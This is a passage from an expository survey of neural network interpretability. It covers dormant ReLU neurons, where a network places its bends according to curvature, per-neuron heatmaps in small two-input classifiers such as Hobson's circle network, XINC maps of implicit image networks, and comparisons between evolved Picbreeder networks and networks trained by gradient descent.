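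The neuron is dormant if $s_i$ does not exceed a chosen threshold. A dead neuron has a score of 0, but a neuron with a low score need not be dead or unimportant. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest, in a layer with an average activation of 1. Its score is 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.1 it is dormant, although the network may depend on it for that 1%. Strictly, only dead neurons receive no gradient, although papers in this field often state this of all dormant neurons.

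In one comparison in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which studies networks that learn from changing data, about 50% of neurons were dormant after ordinary training and about 62% with ReDo, a method that periodically resets dormant neurons. These figures may not apply to a network that trains once on a fixed data set, since *SingularClip* (2026) describes growing dormancy as a feature of training on changing data. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports rising dormancy in large, densely connected networks that learn by trial and error.

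Researchers originally studied dormancy as a sign that a network was losing plasticity, the ability to learn new things. But *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* cites evidence that the number of dead neurons does not reliably indicate how much plasticity a network has lost. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that three repair methods for networks that control several agents at once worked better when they targeted "stagnant" neurons, which are defined differently from dormant ones.

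Weight decay widens the gap between idle and working neurons. *Load Balancing Neurons* explains that it shrinks the weights of both, but only a working neuron has a gradient to oppose the shrinkage. If a dead neuron's bias shrinks at the same rate as its incoming weights, the sum of its weighted inputs and bias stays negative and the neuron stays dead. If weight decay doesn't apply to biases, the incoming weights shrink until that sum is close to the bias alone, so a dead neuron with a positive bias eventually switches on again.

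Dead neurons can also revive if the data change or, in a deep network, if earlier layers learn to send different signals. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes a penalty that favours weight vectors at right angles to one another. When the weight vectors of working neurons move, the penalty also turns those of dead neurons, which may bring some back into use.

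A dead neuron's leave-one-out score is 0, but its Shapley value may not be, because ablating earlier neurons in a deep network might switch it on. Neuron death explains why some neurons contribute nothing, but not why the rest contribute unequally.

### The shape of the target function

Part of the unevenness comes from the task. Approximating a function that is nearly straight in one region and sharply curved in another requires more bends in the curved region. With one input, a hidden layer of $n$ ReLU neurons can produce at most $n$ bends. *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) notes that some bends may coincide and others may lie outside the interval of interest, so the number of useful bends can be smaller.

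Where should a limited number of bends go? Suppose that the segments join points on the curve, and that the second derivative of the function, its curvature, is roughly $M$ over a segment of length $\ell$. The largest gap between the curve and the straight line is then

$$\frac{M\,\ell^2}{8}$$

The largest error is smallest when all segments have equal errors. Otherwise, moving a bend from a region with small errors to one with large errors could reduce it. Equal errors require $\ell$ to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so the density of bends should be proportional to $\sqrt{M}$, which makes bends 10 times denser where the curvature is 100 times greater.

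For example, suppose the curvature is 1 between 0 and 1 and 100 between 1 and 2, and 110 segments are available. The best division puts 10 segments in the flatter half and 100 in the more curved half, which makes the largest error 0.00125 in both. Putting 55 segments in each half would raise the largest error to about 0.0041, more than three times as large. With the best division, the slope changes by about 0.1 at each bend in the flatter half and by about 1 at each bend in the more curved half, so the neurons in the more curved half are stronger as well as more numerous.

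The factor of 10 depends on how one measures error. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the corresponding rule for adaptive splines, which are chains of segments with movable bends. The rule's exponent of 2/5 corresponds to minimising the average squared error, and makes bends about 6.3 times denser where the curvature is 100 times greater. *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (2026) derives another rule by writing the function as a continuous sum of ReLUs and drawing neurons from it at random. The density of bends is then proportional to the curvature, apart from a weighting factor. Without that factor, every bend would have the same change of slope.

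| Rule for placing bends | Density where curvature is 100 times greater | Slope change per bend there |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum error | 10 times | 10 times |
| Smallest average squared error | 6.3 times | 15.8 times |
| Equal slope change at every bend | 100 times | the same |

In each row, the two factors multiply to 100 because the curvature determines the total change of slope in a region. *Collective evolution of weights in wide neural networks* (2018) shows, for wide networks that take a single number as input, that the curvature does not determine how many neurons share that change. If an interpreter finds many bends in one region, the network's output probably curves there, but the interpreter cannot infer the target's curvature from the number of neurons.

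A neuron contributes everywhere it is on, not just near its bend. A neuron that switches on at $x = 0.3$ and stays on to the right contributes from there to the end of the interval, and its contribution grows with distance from the bend. Its effect is confined to a small region only if the bend lies near an edge of the data or if other neurons cancel it further along. With two inputs, the bend becomes a line across the plane, and the neuron is on everywhere on one side of it.

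Gradient training may not find any of these arrangements. The formulas require knowing the curvature everywhere, but training uses only the errors at the data points, so a sharp turn between two points has no effect on the loss. Gradient descent also moves bends only indirectly, by adjusting weights and biases, and it can get stuck where no small change helps, even if a different arrangement would fit better. If the starting weights are large, the bends may stay near their random starting points. If they are very small, the bends gather in a few places, and several neurons may share a bend while a curved stretch elsewhere has none. Weight decay does not reliably correct this. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that, for networks with a single input number, weight decay favours functions whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, which means straight segments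 with isolated bends. But the penalty does not depend on where those bends lie unless it includes the biases.

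## Small networks on a two-dimensional input: heatmaps of each neuron

When a network takes only two input numbers, each input is a point on a plane, and a neuron's activation or contribution is a single number at each point. A heatmap of that number over a grid of points can show everything the neuron does within the plotted region, except between the grid points. A grid of 200 by 200 points takes 40,000 evaluations, which an ordinary laptop finishes in moments, and a layer of 20 neurons gives 20 heatmaps.

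A heatmap cannot cover the whole input space when the input has many dimensions. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so researchers can draw only slices through the space of possible images. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows one such slice, a plane through three training images with different labels. A neuron that appears inactive on that plane may be active elsewhere in the space.

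### Half of the plane for each neuron

Much of the spatial selectivity in these heatmaps follows from the definition of a ReLU neuron, whose geometry Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk derive in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024). The sum $w \cdot x + b$ that enters a neuron in the first hidden layer is zero along a straight line perpendicular to $w$, at a distance of $|b|/\|w\|$ from the origin. The activation is zero on the side of the line where the sum is negative, and on the other side it is $\|w\|$ times the distance from the line. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −5 switches on along a line at a distance of 1 from the origin, and half a unit beyond that line its activation is 2.5. *Some experiments to help me understand* (2024), a blog post about small ReLU networks, compares the resulting surface to a creased sheet of paper.

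Even a ReLU neuron with random weights has a line separating the inputs where it is off from those where it is on. If an untrained network's heatmaps show one neuron active at the top left and another at the bottom right, this reflects the shape of the ReLU, not a learned division of labour. Training can only move these lines and change how steeply the activations rise. If a line moves out of the frame, the neuron is either off at every visible point or on at every visible point.

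Several lines cut the plane into polygons, and a different set of neurons is on in each. Eight neurons have $2^8 = 256$ conceivable on-off patterns, but Jane Street's *Visualizing piecewise linear neural networks* points out that at most 37 of them can occur on a plane. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line it crosses, so eight lines give at most $1 + 8 + 28 = 37$ regions. Within each region the network's output is a flat, possibly tilted surface, so the regions are called linear regions.

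A neuron in the second hidden layer receives the first layer's activations, whose slopes change at the first-layer lines. Its boundary is therefore straight within each region and bends wherever it crosses one of those lines. The boundary can form a closed loop, so a deeper neuron can be active only in a small patch, which is impossible for a first-layer neuron on raw coordinates.

### Enclosing a disc with straight lines

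Suppose a network classifies points as inside or outside a disc of radius 1. A simple solution uses $n$ neurons whose lines touch the disc at evenly spaced points. Each neuron is off on the side of its line that contains the disc, and the network outputs "outside" if any neuron is on. The region classified as "inside" is then a regular polygon around the disc, with area $n \tan(\pi/n)$. The disc's area is $\pi$, so the polygon is 27% too large with 4 neurons, 5.5% with 8 and 1.3% with 16.

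If we delete one of the eight neurons, the two neighbouring edges extend until they meet. The answer changes only in the triangle this adds beside the missing edge, which has an area of about 0.17. The deleted neuron was on across the whole half-plane beyond its edge, but outside the triangle at least one other neuron is also on there, so the output is still "outside". A map of the neuron's activation therefore covers a far larger area than a map of the inputs where deleting it changes the answer.

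The triangle's size depends on how many neurons are spaced around the circle. With 16 neurons, it shrinks to about 0.016, less than a tenth of its previous size, although each neuron still forms its own stretch of the boundary. With four neurons, deleting one turns the square into a strip that extends without limit. A neuron can therefore have a small leave-one-out score because it has close neighbours rather than because its job is unimportant.

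The effect of deleting two of the eight neurons depends on whether they are adjacent. Deleting two on opposite sides adds two separate triangles with a total area of about 0.34. Deleting two adjacent neurons adds about 1.17, more than three times as much, because each neuron limits the area added when the other is deleted.

The percentages above apply only if one active neuron is enough to make the network answer "outside". A network can instead add up the activations and answer "outside" when the total passes a threshold. Suppose we move the eight lines inwards to a distance of 0.9 from the centre and set the threshold at 0.1. In the middle of an edge, one neuron must reach 0.1 by itself, which happens at a distance of 1. Near a corner, two neurons are active and their sum reaches 0.1 before either does alone, which cuts off the corner. The accepted region then has 16 sides and is 3.7% too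 large instead of 5.5%, still with eight neurons. Counting the neurons that face the boundary therefore does not reveal how many edges the boundary has.

### Why loss heatmaps light up near the boundary

A heatmap may also show the loss instead of the output. For a network that classifies points, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Let $z$ be the network's score for "inside" minus its score for "outside". The network converts it into a probability of "inside", $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. If $t$ is 1 for points that are truly inside and 0 for the others, the loss and its derivative are

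$$\ell = -t \ln p - (1 - t)\ln(1 - p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dz} = p - t$$

The derivative is the predicted probability minus the true one. To see the role of a single neuron, we can multiply its activation by a switch $s_j$, which is 1 when the neuron works normally and 0 when it is deleted. With $v_j$ as the neuron's outgoing weight towards $z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the switch is

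$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = (p - t)\; v_j\, h_j(x)$$

The second part, $v_j h_j(x)$, is the neuron's contribution to the score. The first part, $p - t$, is the same for every neuron and is close to zero wherever the network is both confident and right. A well-trained network is uncertain mainly near the boundary, so the loss gradients of all its neurons are visible mainly there, even if their contributions extend much further. Where the network is confident and wrong, $p - t$ is close to 1 or −1, and the map is bright.

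The disc network with lines at a distance of 0.9 shows how much the two kinds of map can differ. If its score is 4 minus 40 times the summed activations, its answer changes from "inside" to "outside" at a distance of 1 in the direction that each neuron faces. The table tracks one neuron at increasing distances from the centre in the direction it faces.

| Distance from centre | Contribution to the score | Loss gradient | Answer if the neuron is deleted |
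|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | inside (right) |
| 0.95 | −2 | +0.24 | inside (right) |
| 1.05 | −6 | −0.72 | inside (wrong) |
| 1.2 | −12 | −0.004 | inside (wrong) |
| 1.5 | −24 | practically 0 | outside (right) |

The contribution keeps growing with distance, while the loss gradient is large only close to the boundary and changes sign there. At a distance of 0.95, the neuron slightly raises the loss because it pushes the network towards classifying a point inside the disc as "outside". At 1.2, the loss is nearly flat around the neuron's normal strength, so the neuron seems hardly to matter if judged by the gradient, but deleting it raises the loss there from almost nothing to about 4.

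The average loss gradient is even less informative about a neuron's importance. Changing a neuron's switch has the same effect as rescaling its outgoing weights. If training without a weight penalty has fully converged, no such rescaling can improve the average training loss, so the gradient with respect to every switch averages to zero. An indispensable neuron then has the same average as a useless one, because the areas of its map where it helps and where it hurts cancel.

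### A 20-neuron network that recognises a circle

Hobson (2022) examined a network of this type in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong. The first post, *Exploring toy neural nets under node removal. Section 1*, describes a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons and two outputs, "inside" and "outside". Hobson trained it on 1,000 random points from a square with side length 2. About 63% of the points lie inside the circle, because the code compares the squared distance from the centre with $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which makes the radius about 0.89. A comment in the code incorrectly gives the share as half.

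The heatmaps of the loss gradient, one for each neuron, fall into two groups. Most neurons cut off part of the space, as in the polygon example, by marking all points far enough in one direction as outside. Each of their maps shows an improvement just beyond the circle on that side and a small loss of accuracy just within it. In Hobson's reading, the other four neurons (0, 9, 10 and 19) act as a bias. They push every point towards "inside" regardless of the input, which improves accuracy within the circle and reduces it just outside.

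In these four maps, colour appears only in a ring around the circle. A neuron with the same output everywhere would produce exactly this ring through the factor $p - t$, so the ring is not evidence that the neurons specialise in the boundary. It also doesn't confirm that they ignore their input completely, because it shows little of what they do in the middle. A map of their activations would show whether their output varies with the input.

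If the four neurons really are constant, the output layer's bias could supply the same constant. Hobson used zero ablation, which removes the neurons' contribution. If such neurons supplied the constant of 4 in the disc network above, zeroing them would leave a score that is never above zero, so the network would never give "inside" a probability above 50%. Mean ablation would have no effect, because a constant neuron's output already equals its mean.

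The neurons differed greatly in importance. The complete network had a loss of 0.117, and deleting neuron 14 alone raised it only to 0.119. Hobson also deleted neurons at random, testing three probabilities of keeping each neuron and measuring the loss for 1,000 random selections at each probability.

| Average share of neurons kept | Mean loss | Range of about two thirds of the losses, from the fitted curves |
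|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.03 | 0.59 to 1.44 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.43 to 1.31 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.89 |

A network that ignored its input and always gave "inside" a probability of 63% would have a loss of about 0.66. The trained network's average loss was higher than that once half of its neurons were removed, so it must have been confidently wrong about many points. The remaining neurons contributed as strongly to the output as before, but the neurons that had offset them were gone. The ranges are wide and overlap, with some networks that kept half of their neurons performing better than many that kept three quarters, so it also mattered which neurons remained, not just how many.

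The gradients in the networks with half of their neurons deleted are consistent with this. Slightly strengthening a neuron that was still on made the loss a little worse on average, while slightly switching on a deleted one improved it. Hobson, who used the logarithm of the loss, had not expected this difference. For the loss itself, the difference follows from convexity. The loss is a convex function of each switch, so its slope cannot be lower at 100% than at 0%.

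Hobson then tested how the loss changes between one selection of neurons and its exact opposite. Starting with a random half of the neurons switched on, Hobson switched each neuron to its opposite state, one at a time in random order. After five or six switches, the loss no longer had any clear correlation with its starting value, but once every neuron had been switched, the correlation was positive again. If a random half of the neurons performed well, the other half usually did too.

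Hobson suspects that balance explains this. A selection would work if about equal numbers of its neurons bound the circle at the top, bottom, left and right. The full network is balanced, so removing a balanced half leaves another balanced half. In the octagon, for example, four alternate neurons form a square around the disc, and the other four form another square, turned by 45 degrees. Four neighbouring neurons, however, leave the accepted region open on one side, and the other four leave it open on the opposite side.

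A commenter on the post, TLW, suspected that the result holds only because the network has a single hidden layer. The algebra gives some support to this doubt. With one hidden layer, contributions to the score simply add up. If $S$ is the selection, $S'$ the neurons left out, $N$ the full set and $c$ the constant from the output layer, then at every point

$$z_S(x) + z_{S'}(x) = z_N(x) + c$$

Wherever the selection's score is above half of this total, its complement's score is below half by the same amount. So if a selection stays close to half of the total everywhere, its complement does too. With a second hidden layer, the equation no longer holds in general, because the later neurons respond to combinations of the earlier ones. Hobson agreed that larger networks needed testing. The experiment also covers only one trained network, so it shows that good complements can occur, but not how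 common they are.

### Other networks that can be drawn

Many people first encounter heatmaps of this kind in TensorFlow Playground, an interactive web page for teaching. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes its design. Each neuron is a small box containing a heatmap of its response to every point in the square. The lines between the boxes show the weights, with thickness for size and colour for sign. Users can watch the heatmaps change during training. In many configurations, the first layer divides the square along nearly straight lines and later layers combine these into curved shapes. In others, a few neurons learn the whole classification and many of the rest have little effect on the result.

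The boxes show activations, so to judge a neuron's contribution the user also has to look at the lines leading out of its box. In the large output map, the background colour shows the network's prediction and the intensity shows how confident that prediction is, according to the notes on the live page by Smilkov and Carter.

The blog post with the paper analogy shows networks of 10 and 500 neurons learning to reproduce a picture of a circle. The creases gathered in groups instead of spreading evenly, even though a circle looks the same from every direction. The post leaves the reason open. One possible reason is that neurons turn towards a few shared directions as their weights grow, which Maennel and colleagues derived for small starting weights. The network also drew a surprisingly soft edge between black and white. This may be because a sharp edge requires large weights. For example, a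 rise from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 requires a slope of 100.

Other researchers draw only the boundaries at which neurons switch on or off. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots every region for networks with five neurons per layer and either two or five hidden layers. For target functions with several peaks and valleys, the boundaries from the deeper network's early layers were long lines across the plane around each peak and valley, and those from its later layers formed smaller patterns within them. A neuron's depth therefore affects how local its map looks, so differences between the maps of a first-layer neuron and a fifth-layer neuron partly reflect their depth.

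The program SplineCam computes these boundaries exactly on any chosen plane, including for large image networks. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) used it on networks that learn each point's distance from an outline. Many neurons had boundaries close to the outline. With the same architecture, the boundaries formed a much finer pattern for a complicated outline than for a simple one, which fits the theory that more curvature requires more bends.

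The training method can change how many regions a network divides its input into, even when the data is the same. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained networks with five layers of 64 neurons on a standard set of points that form two interlocking crescents. A classifier trained with labels divided the plane into 9,232 regions, while a network trained by self-distillation divided it into 3,602. Self-distillation uses no labels and teaches a network to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same input. They counted regions by recording which neurons were on at each point of a grid, which can miss regions smaller than the spacing between points.

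### Colour scales, coordinates and controls

Colour scales are probably the easiest part of a set of heatmaps to misread. Suppose one neuron's contribution ranges from 0 to −20 and another's from 0 to −0.2, with the same boundary. If each map uses the full range of colours for its own values, the two pictures are identical, although one neuron contributes a hundred times as much. Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, scales each image separately unless the user sets common limits. Hobson does not state whether the 20 maps in the circle experiment share a scale, so differences in brightness between them are not reliable evidence of differences in importance.

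Giving each neuron its own colour scale can also make a nearly constant neuron look selective. If its contribution varies only from 3.0 to 3.1, the map still runs from the darkest colour to the brightest, and the neuron seems to contribute in only one corner. A scale centred on zero and shared by all neurons avoids both errors, but weak neurons then appear blank. Keeping separate scales and printing each neuron's largest contribution next to its map shows both the size and the pattern.

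Plots of linear regions don't show the size of each neuron's contribution. A neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.001 produces the same line as one with a weight of 10, and both add to the number of regions, although the output barely bends at the first neuron's line. Hobson plotted the network's output over a larger area than the training points covered, to see how it behaves beyond them. In a contribution map drawn over such an area, the most striking part may lie where the network had no training data, because ReLU contributions keep growing with distance from the line.

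Whether a neuron is on across a half-plane depends on how the network receives its inputs. TensorFlow Playground lets users add the squares of the two coordinates as extra inputs. A single neuron that computes $\max(0,\; x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.8)$ is off inside a circle of radius 0.89 and on outside it, so it can do what Hobson's network used 20 neurons to do. With a periodic input, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\; \sin(4\pi x_1) - 0.5)$ is on in two separate stripes between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$. Humayun and colleagues trained a network with periodic inputs and saw the boundaries of some neurons repeat across the plane. The network's neurons helped to fit several distant parts of the image at once, so describing each neuron by a single region would have been wrong.

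How we interpret a neuron depends on the choice of coordinates, even when the neuron and its heatmap stay the same. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) studies networks that classify points by quadrant. A neuron that computes $\max(0, x)$ seems to represent one feature, the sign of $x$, while one that computes $\max(0, x + y)$ seems to mix two. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the second neuron depends on one coordinate and the first on both.

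Bleher also compared trained networks with untrained ones, a control that few demonstrations include. For each quadrant, the method searched for groups of neurons in which suppressing some changes another. It found at most 23 such groups per quadrant in networks that Bleher had built by hand for the task, and up to 365 in the trained networks. Networks with random weights gave similar counts, so the high counts in trained networks are not, on their own, evidence of rich learned structure. For one of the two architectures, 5 of the 12 counts from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's count for the same quadrant. Drawing the same maps for an untrained copy of a network takes little effort, and any pattern that appears in both does not need to be explained by learning.

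## Networks trained to generate images: which neurons affect which pixels

A picture is also a function on a plane, with a colour at each point. An implicit neural representation is a network fitted to this function for a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates as input and outputs the amounts of red, green and blue there. After training, the weights can replace the image file, which makes such networks useful for compression. A related design for video takes a frame number as input and outputs the whole frame. As with the circle classifier, a heatmap can show what each neuron does at every point. However, a photograph of a street is far more complicated than a circle, and most neurons in a network trained on one aren't confined to one side of the picture.

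### How XINC maps neurons to pixels

Padmanabhan, Gwilliam and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Implicit Neural Canvas*, used a method called XINC to map the neurons of a coordinate network and a convolutional video network, NeRV. They used frames of 128 by 256 pixels from videos of streets and other scenes. The coordinate network converts a pixel's position into 208 numbers by evaluating sine and cosine waves with random frequencies and directions at that position. These Fourier features pass through two hidden layers of 104 ReLU neurons each and then to three output neurons, one per colour. The coordinate network has 32,971 parameters and represents one frame. NeRV has 978,557 parameters and represents a video of about 30 frames, so the two have similar numbers of parameters per frame.

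For the coordinate network, the map of neuron $j$ gives, at each pixel, the sum of the neuron's inputs $v_i$ multiplied by their weights:

$$c_j = \sum_i v_i\, w_{ij}$$

This sum is the neuron's input, before the ReLU and the outgoing weights are applied, although Padmanabhan and colleagues call it a contribution. It is a contribution in the sense of the earlier sections only for the three output neurons. The maps of these three neurons are the red, green and blue channels of the image, apart from a constant, which is why the last layer's maps resemble the image.

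In NeRV, XINC maps individual kernels rather than whole filters. A kernel is the grid of weights that a filter applies to one of its input channels. In the last layer, the kernels' outputs add up to the final colours, apart from an optional nonlinear function at the end. For earlier layers, XINC enlarges each kernel's output to the size of the frame and blurs it to allow for the reach of later kernels, but it doesn't use those kernels' weights. These maps therefore show where a kernel is active and which pixels it could affect, not how the picture would change without it.

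### Objects, colours, edges and places

To find out what the neurons' contributions depend on, Padmanabhan and colleagues grouped each frame's pixels in four ways: by object, by colour, by edge and texture features, and by position in a grid of equal rectangles. If a neuron's contribution were unrelated to a grouping, each group's share of that contribution would equal its share of the area. For example, if the sky fills 20% of the frame but receives 30% of a neuron's contribution, it receives 50% more than expected. The spread of these percentage differences across the groups measures how strongly the neuron's contribution depends on the grouping.

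The spread was high for objects, colours and edge features, and low for the grid. One block of NeRV depended somewhat on position, but Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the networks as "almost entirely space-agnostic". The main pattern held in frames from five more videos.

Two hypothetical neurons show what the grid test can detect and what it can miss. Suppose we divide the frame into four vertical strips. The first neuron is off in the left half and rises steadily from the middle to the right edge, like a first-layer neuron on raw coordinates. The strips receive 0%, 0%, 25% and 75% of its contribution, so the standard deviation across strips is 122% of the mean. The second neuron is on in eight identical vertical stripes, two in each strip, and off in the other half of the frame. Each strip receives 25% of its contribution, so the standard deviation is zero. The low spreads are therefore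 good evidence against half-plane neurons, but they don't rule out neurons that depend on position at a scale finer than the grid.

The high spread for objects is harder to interpret because some objects cover few pixels, and averages over small regions vary more. If a neuron's contribution varied at random from pixel to pixel, its average over 25 pixels would fluctuate ten times as much as its average over 2,500. Dividing by the expected contribution doesn't remove this difference. A fairer comparison would move the outline of each object to random places in the frame and measure the spread again, but Padmanabhan and colleagues report no such control. They conclude that the neurons follow low-level features that often coincide with objects, and don't claim that the neurons recognise the objects themselves. A neuron's contributions to two objects of the same category were not especially similar,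 and grouping by colour or by edges gave spreads about as high as grouping by object.

The video network provides further evidence that content matters more than position. A kernel tied to one part of the frame would gain and lose objects as they passed through, but each kernel's contribution to a given object stayed fairly constant from frame to frame, even for many objects that moved. The changes that did occur were concentrated around moving objects, including the background they uncovered.

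### Many contributors and many idle neurons

XINC found that most pixels depend on many neurons, but that nearly half of the neurons in the coordinate network's second layer contributed almost nothing. These results are compatible because if 52 of 104 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, the index of distributed computation would still be 0.85.

The counting rule also makes the working neurons appear to contribute to more pixels. A neuron counts as contributing to a pixel if it supplies more than an equal share of the layer's total, which for 104 neurons is just under 1%. With half the layer idle, the others supply almost 2% on average, so a typical working neuron can pass the threshold at most pixels. Each of the three output neurons must supply more than a third. They passed their threshold at more pixels than neurons in earlier layers passed theirs, but comparing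 a group of 3 with a group of 104 provides little evidence about specialisation.

Padmanabhan and colleagues call the idle neurons dead and suggest they help explain why engineers can prune such networks heavily with little loss of quality. The maps alone don't show that these neurons are dead in the strict sense. If XINC keeps the sign of the sum, a neuron with a strongly negative sum at every pixel falls below the threshold everywhere, and its ReLU is always off. If XINC uses only the size of the sum, an idle neuron must have a sum near zero. Ablating these neurons and measuring the change in the picture would show directly whether they matter.

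The work is also uneven across the frame. Bright areas received the largest total contributions, but edges and textures received more than their brightness would suggest. NeRV in particular used many more kernels for edges than for smooth areas. In dark areas, a pixel can be black because nothing contributes to it or because large positive and negative contributions cancel. In the second case, deleting a neuron could produce a bright spot.

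### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

XINC describes only networks trained in the usual way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares such networks with unusual ones from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated and recombined the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Nobody set a target image, and users could continue from one another's results. The networks began small and gained neurons and connections over the generations.

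Kumar and colleagues selected three of the results, a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The networks take a pixel's two coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and return its hue, saturation and brightness. Their neurons use various nonlinear functions, including sine waves and bell curves. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to reproduce the skull on the evolved network's own sparse wiring, so they converted each evolved network into an equivalent one with ordinary, fully connected layers. They then trained networks with the same layers from random weights, using all 65,536 pixels for 100,000 steps. The resulting pictures were practically identical to the originals.

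The activation maps of the hidden neurons looked very different in the evolved and trained networks. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and continued through the later ones, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained skull network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular, finely patterned maps. The trained butterfly network encoded the left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network represented the background, body and stem separately, while the trained one mixed them.

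Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as the shape of a wing, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because functions that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation". They suggest that large models may have the same defect, but their evidence for this is mainly inconsistent behaviour rather than a complete inspection of the neurons.

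A neuron that is active in only one wing of the butterfly is not necessarily a specialist, because the network may have learned to draw each wing separately. In the evolved network, a neuron for both wings is less localised but closer to having a single function. An important neuron also need not compute anything new. After the evolved skull network is converted to regular layers, it has only 24 distinct activation patterns, and many of its neurons only copy a value to the next layer. If a value has no other route, deleting any one copy cuts it off, so each copy can have a high leave-one-out score.

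Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights to see how the image changed. In the evolved networks, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, another made it wink, and another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorted the image and almost always broke its symmetry. The published examples show each method at its best, though Kumar and colleagues tried to keep them representative and released the full set. They compared the changes by eye and did not score them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains in causal terms that two representations can be equivalent when we only observe the outputs and still differ when we intervene.

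Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only ReLU neurons, to test whether the mixture of nonlinear functions had caused the disorder. These networks also gave irregular maps, although many neurons in the skull network showed a recognisable skull overlaid with fine patterns that cancelled out by the final layer. It is a matter of judgement whether this network is as fractured as the original trained one.

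Another objection is that the order might be spread over combinations of neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which replaces the neurons of a layer with the combinations that vary most across the picture. The resulting maps were slightly more orderly than before but still much less orderly than the evolved network's. The researchers also varied weights along random directions, which amounts to varying a single weight in a randomly chosen set of combinations, and again only the evolved network's skull kept its symmetry.

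A short argument supports their conclusion about symmetry. Any combination of symmetric maps is symmetric. If a layer could be rewritten entirely in terms of symmetric combinations, each original neuron would be a combination of these and so would also be symmetric. The trained network's neurons are not symmetric, so the layer can't be rewritten this way. The argument doesn't cover the separation of parts. A layer could still contain one combination for the eyes and another for the mouth, since the principal components and random directions need not match these combinations.

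### Can gradient descent find orderly neurons?

The evolved networks differed from those trained by gradient descent in more than the search method. They were also sparse, and their ancestors had been selected by people who liked symmetrical pictures. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm built much larger networks than the originals when it had to reproduce a fixed Picbreeder image. They infer that pursuing a fixed target may matter more than using gradients. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that Picbreeder favoured networks whose mutations gave varied and appealing pictures, while gradient descent optimises only quantitative performance.

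In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the role of an evolved network's wiring. They preserved its pattern of connections by keeping every weight that was exactly 0 or 1, then randomised the other weights and trained them by gradient descent. Many of the resulting maps had left-right symmetry, though the order was only partial and depended on the training settings.

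Do and colleagues also pruned a dense network by repeatedly removing one of any two neurons in a layer whose maps were very similar, retraining after each round. In one example, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining maps were clearer and more symmetrical. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect, so it mattered which connections remained as well as how many. For each image, the maps were also most orderly at a particular number of layers, and adding or removing a few layers made them less so.

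To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight slightly and used a model that can interpret images to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three of Kumar and colleagues' images, while removing similar neurons gave scores above 0. The score measures robustness as much as order, because a weight also passes if changing it hardly affects the picture. Do and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the score imperfect.

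*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the butterfly experiment and again found irregular neurons after ordinary training. The study then added a second network that tried to compress the activations, and penalised the first network for whatever the second could not reconstruct. In one version, the second network had to pass each neuron's entire map through a layer of two neurons. Some networks trained this way had much more symmetrical maps, although the results varied with the random start and the butterfly's body came out slightly worse. The version that compressed whole maps also produced many redundant neurons, so regular maps do not guarantee that a network divides work efficiently among its neurons.

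These results weaken any claim that gradient descent cannot produce orderly neurons, but they don't contradict the observation that ordinary training on these images usually doesn't produce them. Kumar and colleagues had left open the possibility that other ways of using gradients might work. *Are UFOs Real?* has four authors, two of whom also worked on the original study, so it is not a fully independent replication. All the direct evidence on evolved networks comes from a small set of simple, mostly symmetrical pictures.

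### Hair, teeth and eyes in a face generator

Unlike all of these networks, a face generator draws many pictures and receives no coordinates. Dixit and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on photographs of celebrities. Its generator turns a list of random numbers into a face, and a second network is trained to distinguish the generated faces from real ones. The generator has six layers with 1,987 filters in total. The researchers calculated each filter's Shapley mode, which is a map of its Shapley values over the pixels. These maps measure effects on the finished picture, unlike XINC's.

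Filters in the first layer contributed to large features of the face, and those in later layers contributed to edges and textures. In classifiers, the order is usually reversed. The last layer had only three filters, one per colour channel, so their specialisation follows from the design.

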